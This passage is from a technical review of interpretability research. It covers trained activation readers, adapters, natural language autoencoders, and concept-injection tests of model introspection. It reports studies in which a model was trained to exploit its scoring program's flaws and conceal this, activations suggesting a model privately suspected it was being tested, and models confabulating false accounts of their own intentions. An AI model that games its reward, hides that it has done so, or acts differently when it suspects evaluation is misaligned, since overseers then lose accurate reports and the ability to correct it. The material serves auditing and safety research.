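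An oracle always answers, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it is not trained to express uncertainty. The question can also lead it to invent an answer, and a wrong answer that fits the question is harder to catch than an irrelevant one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on the LatentQA data, simple rewording changed scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked to explain a model's reply to a question about bypassing electronic locks, said that someone had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" because it was easy to remember. Their minimal training recipe probably made these problems worse.

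### Adapters for a frozen model

Fine-tuning the reader means that it is no longer quite the model under study. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, kept the language model entirely frozen, so the reader is the inspected model itself. They inserted vectors as the untrained methods do and trained only the mapping that each vector passes through on its way in. Their simplest mapping is

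$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where α is one number and *b* is a vector as long as *h*. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, that makes 4,097 trainable numbers in front of 8 billion frozen ones. During training, the code inserts *f*(*h*) and adjusts α and *b* to make the correct label more probable.

The labels come from earlier interpretability research. One dataset pairs SAE feature directions with their automatically generated labels. For another, the researchers ran the prompt "Tell me about" followed by each of 49,637 Wikipedia titles, subtracted the average activation, and paired each resulting vector with 15 to 20 descriptions of its topic.

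The researchers tested feature descriptions with generation scoring, in which a model writes new texts to fit a description and the researchers count how often the feature activates on them. Detection scoring tests whether a description can be used to identify which existing texts activate the feature. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on features that the adapters had not seen. Every method had six attempts per feature, and the researchers used separate rounds of scoring to choose among the attempts and to report results.

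| Source of the description | Generation score (%) | Detection score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter with extra low-rank matrix | 69.7 | 0.747 |
| Simplest adapter | 66.8 | 0.760 |
| Automatic label and five paraphrases | 60.4 | 0.701 |
| Automatic label, repeated six times | 50.0 | 0.673 |
| No adapter | 48.1 | 0.538 |

The adapters did better than the labels they were trained on. Pepper and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels, since a mapping fitted to tens of thousands of noisy examples can be more accurate than any one of them. In their headline comparison, the adapters scored 70 per cent and the labels 50, but the label baseline repeats one label six times, so five of its attempts add nothing. Paraphrases are a fairer baseline, and the adapters beat them by about 9 points. With the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the simplest adapter led the paraphrases by only 3 points,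 59.2 to 56.1.

One feature had a poor automatic label, which scored 2 per cent. The label, shared with 50 other features, was that the assistant should complete a code snippet. Without an adapter, the model described the vector as a small hill, an alarm or a formal meeting, depending on the scale. With the adapter, its description was of event listeners and callback functions in code, and it scored 100 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this example for effect. In the smaller Llama model, scores rose similarly, from 0 to 100 per cent, for 30 of 4,541 test features.

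For the Wikipedia vectors, a separate text-embedding model ranked a list of topics by how well they matched each description. The right topic came first for 94 per cent of vectors with a trained adapter and 1 per cent without one. The adapter that reached 94 per cent was far larger than the simplest one, with a full matrix in place of the single number α and 16.8 million trainable parameters. The simplest adapter reached 79 per cent.

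On SAE features, the large adapter memorised its training set. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the labels, was 0.64 on training examples and 1.74 on new ones. Pepper and colleagues attribute this to the SAE features being spread across nearly the whole space, which gives a large matrix much more to memorise. By contrast, over 90 per cent of the variation among the topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions.

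Most of the improvement came from the bias *b*, a single vector that is the same for every activation and so carries no information about any particular one. On SAE features, the loss on new examples was 4.83 with no adapter and 4.54 with a trained scale alone. Adding the bias lowered it to 1.79, and the best adapter of any kind reached 1.62. The bias therefore accounts for about 85 per cent of the total reduction.

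Two further experiments suggest that the bias sets the kind of answer and the activation supplies the subject. When the adapter received a vector of zeros, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. With an adapter trained on labels in capital letters, the model wrote accurate descriptions in capitals. The loss rewards correct format as well as correct meaning, so the 85 per cent doesn't measure what share of the correct descriptions depends on the bias.

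Freezing the model had little effect on accuracy. Pepper and colleagues also trained small LoRA readers on the same data. These identified 81.6 per cent of topics, compared with 82.9 per cent for the adapter without its six attempts. On SAE features, the LoRA readers did slightly better than the adapter, at 62.3 per cent against 59.2.

They then asked whether larger models interpret themselves better than their general ability would predict. They trained full-matrix adapters for Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. As a ceiling, they had each model describe the same topics from its own knowledge without naming them, and scored these descriptions the same way. These scores levelled off at an intermediate size, while the adapters' scores kept rising and closed much of the gap. Untrained readers scored below 2 per cent at every size, even when the right topic only had to be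 among the nearest hundred.

The trend is promising, but it comes from four models in one family. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, and the number of entries in a full matrix grows with the square of that length. The biggest model therefore had both the biggest adapter and the most general ability, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

Adapters trained on these vectors also worked on ordinary activations. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama 3.1 8B answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The researchers generated ten descriptions of the activation at every layer and token of 500 such prompts. At least one description named the unstated intermediate answer for 91 per cent of prompts with the adapter and 56 per cent without it. This is a lenient standard with so many descriptions per prompt. Even on the prompts where both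 methods succeeded, only about 4 per cent of the adapter's descriptions named the entity. As with the untrained methods, the model describing the activations may also have supplied "Plato" from its own knowledge of *The Republic*.

### Natural language autoencoders

All of these methods can train only on activations for which someone has an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, removed that limit with the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA learns to rebuild activations from a simpler form, in this case a few paragraphs of English.

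An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer is a complete copy. It receives an activation from layer ℓ in place of one token of a fixed prompt, and it writes a description. The activation reconstructor is a copy cut off after layer ℓ. It reads the description, and a learned matrix and bias turn its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original vector. The reconstructor never sees the original text, so everything it learns about the activation has to pass through the description. Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation *h* and its reconstruction:

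$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor and *z* is the description. Exact copies of the target model wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers gave both parts a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. The main training phase needs no labels, but the descriptions keep the style of the lists that Claude wrote as labels for the warm start.

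In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds a vector from each. Descriptions whose vectors are closer to the original get more reward, which makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like them. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. An extra penalty keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to those it had after the warm start. Low reconstruction error does not require readable text, and in early experiments without the warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved.

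The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. The bottom of the fraction is the error of a system that ignores the description and always guesses the average. Suppose there are four activations with two entries each, so that their average is (0, 0):

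| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 |
| (−2, 0) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| (0, −2) | (1, −2) | 1 | 4 |

The average error is 1 and the average distance is 4, so the FVE is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Always guessing the average vector would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. The formula compares only vectors, so an FVE of 0.75 doesn't mean that three quarters of the sentences are true.

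The NLAs had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and the finished ones for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

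The NLA's descriptions helped researchers explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a user who had written in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, which suggested to the researchers that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside answers left in the original language. They searched and found such data. They also used an edited description to change the model's output. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, for which its usual second line ended in "rabbit". They changed every reference to a rabbit in the NLA's description to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it produced the intended rhyme.

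A stricter test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Automated investigators with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. But both parts of the NLA began as copies of the altered model, whose weights already held this knowledge, so some of what the verbalizer wrote may have come from its own weights instead of the activation. The Activation Oracle that looked for secret words did not have this advantage.

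NLAs can also describe activations from a model other than the one they were trained on. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues applied NLAs trained on four open models to fine-tuned versions of those models. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For most of the models with a secret word, the description contained it. The verbalizer is a tuned copy of the original model, so its own weights did not contain the secret. Reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models. On models with more general bad habits, the method did worse than the best specialised methods.

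Subtraction makes sense here only if the verbalizer handles vector arithmetic sensibly. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions named the target word, here "queen", 80 to 87 per cent of the time when the vectors came from the words' own tokens. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, or about 576 processor-hours, whereas Pepper and colleagues needed about 10 processor-hours to train an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model. Each description also takes around 500 tokens to write, so describing the activation at every token of a long transcript is impractical.

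### False statements in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their verbalizers made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat through training while reconstruction improved. For example, when the input was a text on Korean history, a description referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real historical source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and confirm anything important by other means.

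In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used the standard recipe to train NLAs on other models (Qwen, Gemma and Apertus). The descriptions became more useful for predicting the models' behaviour, but they also added more and more unsupported details. They see a weakness in the standard reward, which scores a description by the single best guess at the activation. Two descriptions that lead to the same best guess get the same reward, even if one fits a narrow range of activations and the other a wide one. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. It kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

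The reconstructor can only weakly distinguish true claims from false ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also hurt it more than deleting a false claim on an unrelated subject. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore assesses separately whether a claim is true and whether the reconstruction depends on it, because the reconstruction can depend on the wording of a false claim.

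In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to judging descriptions by how well they reconstruct activations, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly saying what the activation does. They imagine a description which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the apologetic words. If so, deleting the explanation, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the edit moved the reconstructed vector.

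They contrast reconstruction scores with tests that intervene in the model. Anthropic researchers had earlier proposed that Claude Haiku 3.5 works out the capital of the state containing Dallas through an internal representation of Texas. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This test could have shown that the explanation was wrong, whereas a reconstruction score doesn't test what an internal state does.

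In the rabbit experiment, editing the description changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that the word "mouse" led the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, which shows that the word identifies a state but not what role that state plays. They are right that the reconstruction score can't establish the state's role. But their examples are thought experiments, and the deletion test covered only claims about the input text, so neither shows how often descriptions of a model's reasoning are false. The successful diagnoses suggest that many of these descriptions are informative, but the evidence for those diagnoses came from separate checks.

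Descriptions are hardest to check where they would be most valuable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. The signs also became rarer when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way. The experiments support the claim that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they did not test whether that state is a suspicion.

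### When longer training makes an audit worse

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether better reconstruction makes descriptions more useful to an investigator. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, so the reader is a trained copy of the model it inspects. They scored the NLAs repeatedly during 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. The results are averages over twelve runs, three for each of four training recipes.

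In some of their tests, the researchers check whether the NLA's descriptions reveal things that the model does not readily say. In one, the model reads prose written between 1700 and 1920, and a judge tries to place the author in one of three periods using only the descriptions. In another, the model must answer a maths problem immediately with just a number, and the researchers check whether the description names a plausible method of solving it. A further test gives the model 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks the right answer, then one in which it marks a wrong answer. If the model gets the last question wrong, the judge must work out from the description whether the square misled it. The researchers determine this independently by also asking the question without the square.

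Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the scores for historical period and maths methods fell, although reconstruction kept improving. The scores for finding secret words and naming concepts the researchers had injected kept rising for most of the training, while those for the misleading square and guessing a blogger's age group stayed flat.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions have limited room, which longer training fills with whatever helps most to rebuild the vector. The period of a book, for example, may matter to an investigator but contribute little to the reconstruction. The scores may instead be flat because an activation holds little information about what the model would have answered under other circumstances, in which case no description of it could show whether the square made the difference.

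The descriptions can still reveal information that the model does not report when asked. Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's age group, period or native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. The far stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage may shrink as models become more capable.

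When the researchers rewarded true claims and penalised false ones throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, largely by becoming vague. Given a test text announcing a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The one trained with this reward mentioned an academic event, probably at a university, that involved Korean language or culture. Applying the reward only in a final 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate and the text only a little vaguer, but the verbalizer also became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the model.

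## Can a model notice a state planted in its activations?

The trained readers described so far work on activations that outside code selects for them. A model that introspects would have to detect the relevant state itself while computing its answer. In a study Anthropic first published in October 2025, Lindsey tested whether Claude models can do this.

Conversation alone cannot show whether a model notices its own internal states, because a researcher has nothing to check its answers against. Lindsey therefore used concept injection, which adds a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations while it is answering, without changing the text. The researcher then knows the correct answer on every trial.

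This ground truth depends on the vector representing the intended concept. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary of the study for general readers, acknowledges that a vector may not mean to the model exactly what the researchers intend. Their main safeguard was to test many different concepts, since a model is unlikely to name dozens of them correctly if the vectors mean something else.

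### Computing and adding a concept vector

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread." and saved the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the model's reply. He did the same for 100 other words, such as "desks", "laughter" and "glaciers", and subtracted their average:

$$v_c = a_c - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} a_w$$

Here *a* is the saved activation, *c* is the concept and *w* runs over the 100 other words. The subtraction removes what all these requests have in common and leaves what is specific to bread. For some demonstrations he instead compared two contrasting prompts, such as one in capital letters and one not.

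During the test, code adds the vector to the residual stream at the same layer. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, who repeated the experiment on two large open models, write this step as

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_c$$

where α is the injection strength. Suppose that activations had only two entries, that the one for "bread" was (5, 1) and that the average was (3, 2). The concept vector would be (2, −1). At strength 2, a residual stream of (10, 4) would become (14, 2).

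Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spaced evenly through each model. The injection began just before the line with the question and continued at every later token, including those in the model's answer.

### What counts as noticing

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the answers.

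A successful answer had to be coherent, say that the model noticed an injected thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. The model also had to report noticing something before or while it named the concept, because once it had written the word, it could identify the concept from its own text. For example, after an injection of "amphitheaters" in a late layer, Opus 4.1 said that it detected nothing and that its state felt like its "typical amphitheaters". It then remarked that this was odd and correctly named the injected thought, but the answer counted as a failure because the word was already in its text. In Golden Gate Claude, an earlier Anthropic demonstration, an injected representation of the Golden Gate Bridge made a model talk about the bridge constantly. The model seemed to recognise its obsession only after it had mentioned the bridge repeatedly.

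These rules put Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness into practice.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the experiment tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | The model must name the injected concept |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | Trials with and without injection differ only in the activations |
| Internality | The state affects the description without passing through the model's written words | The model must report a thought no later than it names the concept |
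| Metacognitive representation | The model represents that it is in the state before it says so | The model must say whether there is an injected thought at all |

The yes-or-no question matters for the last criterion because a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, but the concept of bread doesn't favour "yes" over "no". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model must recognise whether its internal state fits the rest of the context and then report that assessment.

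Some experiments test only whether a model can name the injected concept. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) supplied the start of the model's answer, including the claim to have detected a thought, and examined only the next word. The injected concept ranked first for 49 of 101 words in one model and 93 of 99 in another. Neither model had the chance to answer "no", so these scores are not evidence that either would have noticed the injection.

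### Naming an injected thought

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models (those Anthropic released to customers) never claimed to detect a thought.

With 50 trials per setting, 20 per cent is about ten successes, which is compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 33 per cent. Picking the best of many settings also tends to inflate the result. Guessing still doesn't easily explain the result. Even if the false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, about the highest plausible rate after 100 trials without a false alarm, a guessing model would rarely report a thought, and it would then also have to guess the right word out of thousands.

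At low strengths, the model usually failed to report anything. Sometimes it denied noticing a thought but still mentioned the concept, as when it added, after an injection of "ocean", that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". At high strengths, the concept dominated the answer. An injection of "vegetables" made the model say that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and stronger injections often produced garbled text. The model also missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others, so a weak signal cannot explain every miss.

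Even successful answers contained claims that nobody could check. With "constellations" injected, Opus 4.1 described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in its processing. The experiment supports only the model's claims that it noticed something and that the concept was constellations. Lindsey warns that the rest may be embellishment.

An injection might simply make the model more likely to say yes. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions to which the answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections did not increase the number of "yes" answers. The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to ask the model to talk about a concept of its choice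 if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

Lindsey also injected vectors that represented no particular concept. The model noticed no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, when it noticed 9 in 100. At strength 4, concept vectors with their signs reversed, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as the originals. When the model reported these injections, it named words such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that it made these words up, although it may have been right that something was there. Among real concepts, the model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it also had some success with people, countries, objects and verbs.

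The model's answers depend heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent with one, but only two of the 50 answers under injection suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Using introspective reports to discover an unexpected change inside a model would be more like this test than the main experiment, where the prompt tells the model that a change may occur and how likely it is.

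### Telling a thought from the text

Concept vectors come from activations produced by text, so injecting one might make the model process its input as if the concept's word were written there. Lindsey tested this by injecting a concept at the tokens of an unrelated sentence, such as one about an old clock ticking on the wall. In one run, Lindsey asked the model what word it thought about when it read the sentence, and in another, asked it to repeat the sentence.

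Claude Sonnet 4 scored the first answer by picking the closest match from a list of ten words, one of which was the injected concept. A random guess would be right 10 per cent of the time. The second answer had to reproduce the sentence exactly. Across 50 pairs of sentences and concepts, every model answered both questions correctly far more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 again performed best with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers.

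The injected concept therefore does not replace the text, and the wording of the question determines which of the two the model reports. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, because earlier research had shown that middle and late layers hold representations more abstract than the words themselves. The experiment is also a weaker test of noticing, because the prompt invites a free association, and a model with an urge to say "bread" could do so without recognising anything unusual about its state. Small changes to the prompt also mattered. By Lindsey's informal account, removing the instruction to answer immediately made the Opus models substantially worse, so he treats the result as proof that the ability exists and not as a measure of how general it is.

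### Judging whether a word was intended

In the third experiment, Lindsey again asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but this time he wrote the beginning of its reply himself, a technique known as prefilling, and gave a random word as the answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident, without asking it to examine its internal states. Models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

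A model could reach this verdict by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" is a strange response to a sentence about a crooked painting. It could also consult activations from before the reply, which hold its prediction of what it was about to say. To distinguish these explanations, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word, and left the text unchanged. If the model relied only on the text, its verdict would stay the same.

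Opus 4.1 often changed its answer and accepted the prefilled word as its own. In one example, it explained that it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" followed a line about a crooked painting, then backed away from this explanation. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model disowned the prefilled word less often with the injection. Lindsey measured this reduction against the lower of two baseline rates, one without an injection and one with the vector for a random different word. Injecting the concept after the prefilled word, while he was asking about it, had no similar effect. The reduction was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but many other models showed some.

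The timing is good evidence that the model's verdict depends on earlier activations. It is less clear that these activations represent an intention. The vector might instead make the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looks like a sensible answer. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, which rules out the crudest version of this explanation but not a subtler one. His view that the activations represent an intention has some support, because he recorded each vector when the model was about to talk about the concept.

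On either reading, the model's account of itself was false, because it had not planned to say "bread" and had made up the short story. A report can depend causally on an internal state and still be wrong about where that state came from.

This experiment worked best with injections slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1's layers. Injecting at the layer that worked best in the first two experiments had no effect. Lindsey concludes that the different results come from several mechanisms rather than one general ability.

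### Thinking about a word on instruction

The last experiment tested control instead of reporting. Lindsey told models to write a given sentence and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. In the comparison condition he told them not to think about it. He then measured how closely the activations at each token of the sentence pointed in the direction of the concept vector, using cosine similarity:

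$$\cos(h, v_c) = \frac{h^{\top} v_c}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v_c\rVert}$$

This measure is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. As a baseline, he calculated it for a list of other words unrelated to the prompt.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In most models, the representation stayed above the baseline even when the instruction was not to think about the word. Some trace is expected because attention can carry information from any word in the prompt to later tokens, so the gap between the two instructions is more informative. Incentives had nearly the same effect as instructions: the representation was stronger when the prompt offered a reward for thinking about the word than when it threatened punishment. The gap was much smaller or absent when the prompt merely stated that aquariums do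 or do not exist.

In the Claude 3 models, the representation remained above the baseline in the final layer, where it could affect the choice of the next word. In Opus 4.1 it had fallen back to the baseline by that layer, so the model could hold the concept in its middle layers without becoming more likely to write it. Less capable models usually showed a larger gap between the two instructions, the opposite of the pattern in the other experiments.

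These results show that a model can temporarily change its own activations when asked, without changing its weights. They are not introspective reports, since the model describes nothing, and Lindsey grants that the behavior may not involve introspective awareness as he defines it.

### Differences between models and training methods

The study covered nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable and did best in the three experiments that involve reading internal states. Among the other seven, more capable models did not consistently do better at naming injected thoughts. The results of two closely related models are weak evidence that introspection improves with general ability, although Anthropic considers further improvement likely.

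Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, had a clearer effect. Base models, which had not been through it, often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none. No base model detected injected thoughts more often than its false alarms would explain. A rate of correct answers therefore means little without the rate of false alarms, so Lindsey subtracts the false alarm rate when he compares models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a similar dependence on post-training in open models.

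He also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions, which share the production models' base models but have post-training designed to minimise refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some gave many false alarms, but the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had clearly more correct detections than false alarms. Several did better than the corresponding production models, which were sometimes reluctant to take part. The experiment therefore partly measures willingness to talk about inner states. A low score may mean that a model has learned to deny having thoughts, even if its activations carry a usable signal, and a model that talks freely about its thoughts will produce more false alarms.

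### Narrow windows and unnatural states

Lindsey lists several limits of the study. Success requires the right layer and strength, and the right strength varies by concept. Each experiment used only one or a few prompts, and the results probably depend on the wording. The vectors may carry meanings beyond the intended concept. The Claude models differ from one another in many ways, so the study cannot isolate why some do better.

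The most important limit is that injected vectors do not occur in ordinary use. Injection lets researchers establish what causes a report, but a vector scaled to several times its recorded size may be much easier to notice than the states that arise when a model reads and writes normally. Researchers therefore cannot use a 20 per cent success rate for planted concepts to estimate how often Claude's everyday statements about its reasoning are accurate.

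The mechanism is also unknown. Lindsey speculates that the model can detect activations that are unusual for their context, and that this ability must have developed for another purpose, since training never included injected thoughts. A fixed threshold would not be enough, because what is normal changes with every prompt. He says that a model could have a general system for monitoring its own thoughts and answering any question about them, but that his experiments provide no evidence of one. He thinks the simplest explanation is a set of separate, narrow circuits, some of which may be used mainly for tasks unrelated to introspection.

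## What lies behind the reports of planted states

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so outside researchers have tested Lindsey's findings by repeating concept injection on open-weight models, where anyone can read and alter the activations and retrain the model. Most groups found some version of the effect, but they disagree about its cause. A model might report an injected thought because it detects a disturbance but cannot identify its content. The injection might instead make "yes" more likely whatever the question. Or post-training might have produced a circuit that detects such disturbances, along with habits that keep the model from reporting them.

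### Noticing a disturbance without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald gave Lindsey's prompt to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models. They used his 50 concepts and 771 more nouns, and ran over 61,000 trials with injections on Qwen alone. Neither model claimed to detect a thought in the trials without an injection, but there were only 30 of these on Qwen and 50 on Llama, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

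With an injection at layer 30, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9 per cent of its answers and Llama in 31.7 per cent. These figures leave out garbled and off-topic answers, which strong injections often produce. The models named the right concept far less often, with averages across injection strengths of 13.9 per cent for Qwen and 12.9 per cent for Llama at the best layer.

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8 per cent) were "apple". Llama also guessed "apple" more than any other wrong word, in 21.3 per cent of cases. If the models could read the content of an injection even dimly, an injected "ocean" should sometimes produce "river" or "boat". Instead, the guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words. In Qwen, they still tended to be concrete and pleasant after the researchers removed every "apple" from the data.

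"Apple" seems to be Qwen's default noun, since the model gives it a probability of 97 per cent when told to name a word. But this does not fully explain the guesses. With the injection prompt but no injection, the probability of "apple" never exceeded 0.014 per cent at any layer, and Llama does not favour "apple" when simply asked for a word.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On this account, a model names the right concept only because the injected vector keeps pushing its answer toward that word. In one experiment testing whether detection and naming are separate, they replaced the model's acknowledgement of the instructions, normally "Ok.", with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct names by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of detection by up to 11.4.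 Without an injection, neither model ever claimed to detect a thought after the changed acknowledgement.

In another experiment, the researchers stopped adding the vector before Qwen began its answer. Qwen claimed detection about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. The timing of the answers also fits this. Qwen often claimed to have detected something with its first word. Wrong guesses appeared around the twelfth word, while right ones appeared around the fifteenth when the injection was at layer 20 and around the forty-third when it was at layer 35.

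An intervention can produce an accurate report without acting through the state the report describes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar and colleagues, discusses this problem as "causal bypassing", a term from Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett. It affects naming a planted concept more than noticing one, because the injected vector makes the model more likely to say the word for that concept. A correct name is therefore weaker evidence of introspection than it seems, and it is harder to explain why models say yes when asked whether they notice a planted concept.

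### A general push toward "yes"

Lindsey asked Claude unrelated questions whose answer is no and found that injections did not make it say yes more often. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found the opposite in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept at the tokens of one sentence, asked whether the model had detected a thought there, and measured how far the injection moved the scores of the two possible answers:

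$$\Delta = \big[s(\text{YES}) - s(\text{NO})\big]_{\text{injected}} - \big[s(\text{YES}) - s(\text{NO})\big]_{\text{baseline}}$$

Here *s* is the score before conversion to a probability, and a positive Δ counted as a detection. The strongest injection at the first layer gave an apparent accuracy of 97.3 per cent.

They then asked Llama factual questions like Lindsey's, with the same injections. At that setting Δ was 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and 3.22 for the factual ones. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and their average difference was 0.01. The push toward "yes" therefore accounts for the whole effect in this model. The 97.3 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model's scores favoured "NO" by 3.96 without an injection, so a shift of 3.19 would on average still have left "NO" ahead.

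According to Macar and colleagues, Victor Godet had earlier found a similar shift in Mistral-22B. An injection affected the model's answer to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" about as much as its answer to the question about injected thoughts.

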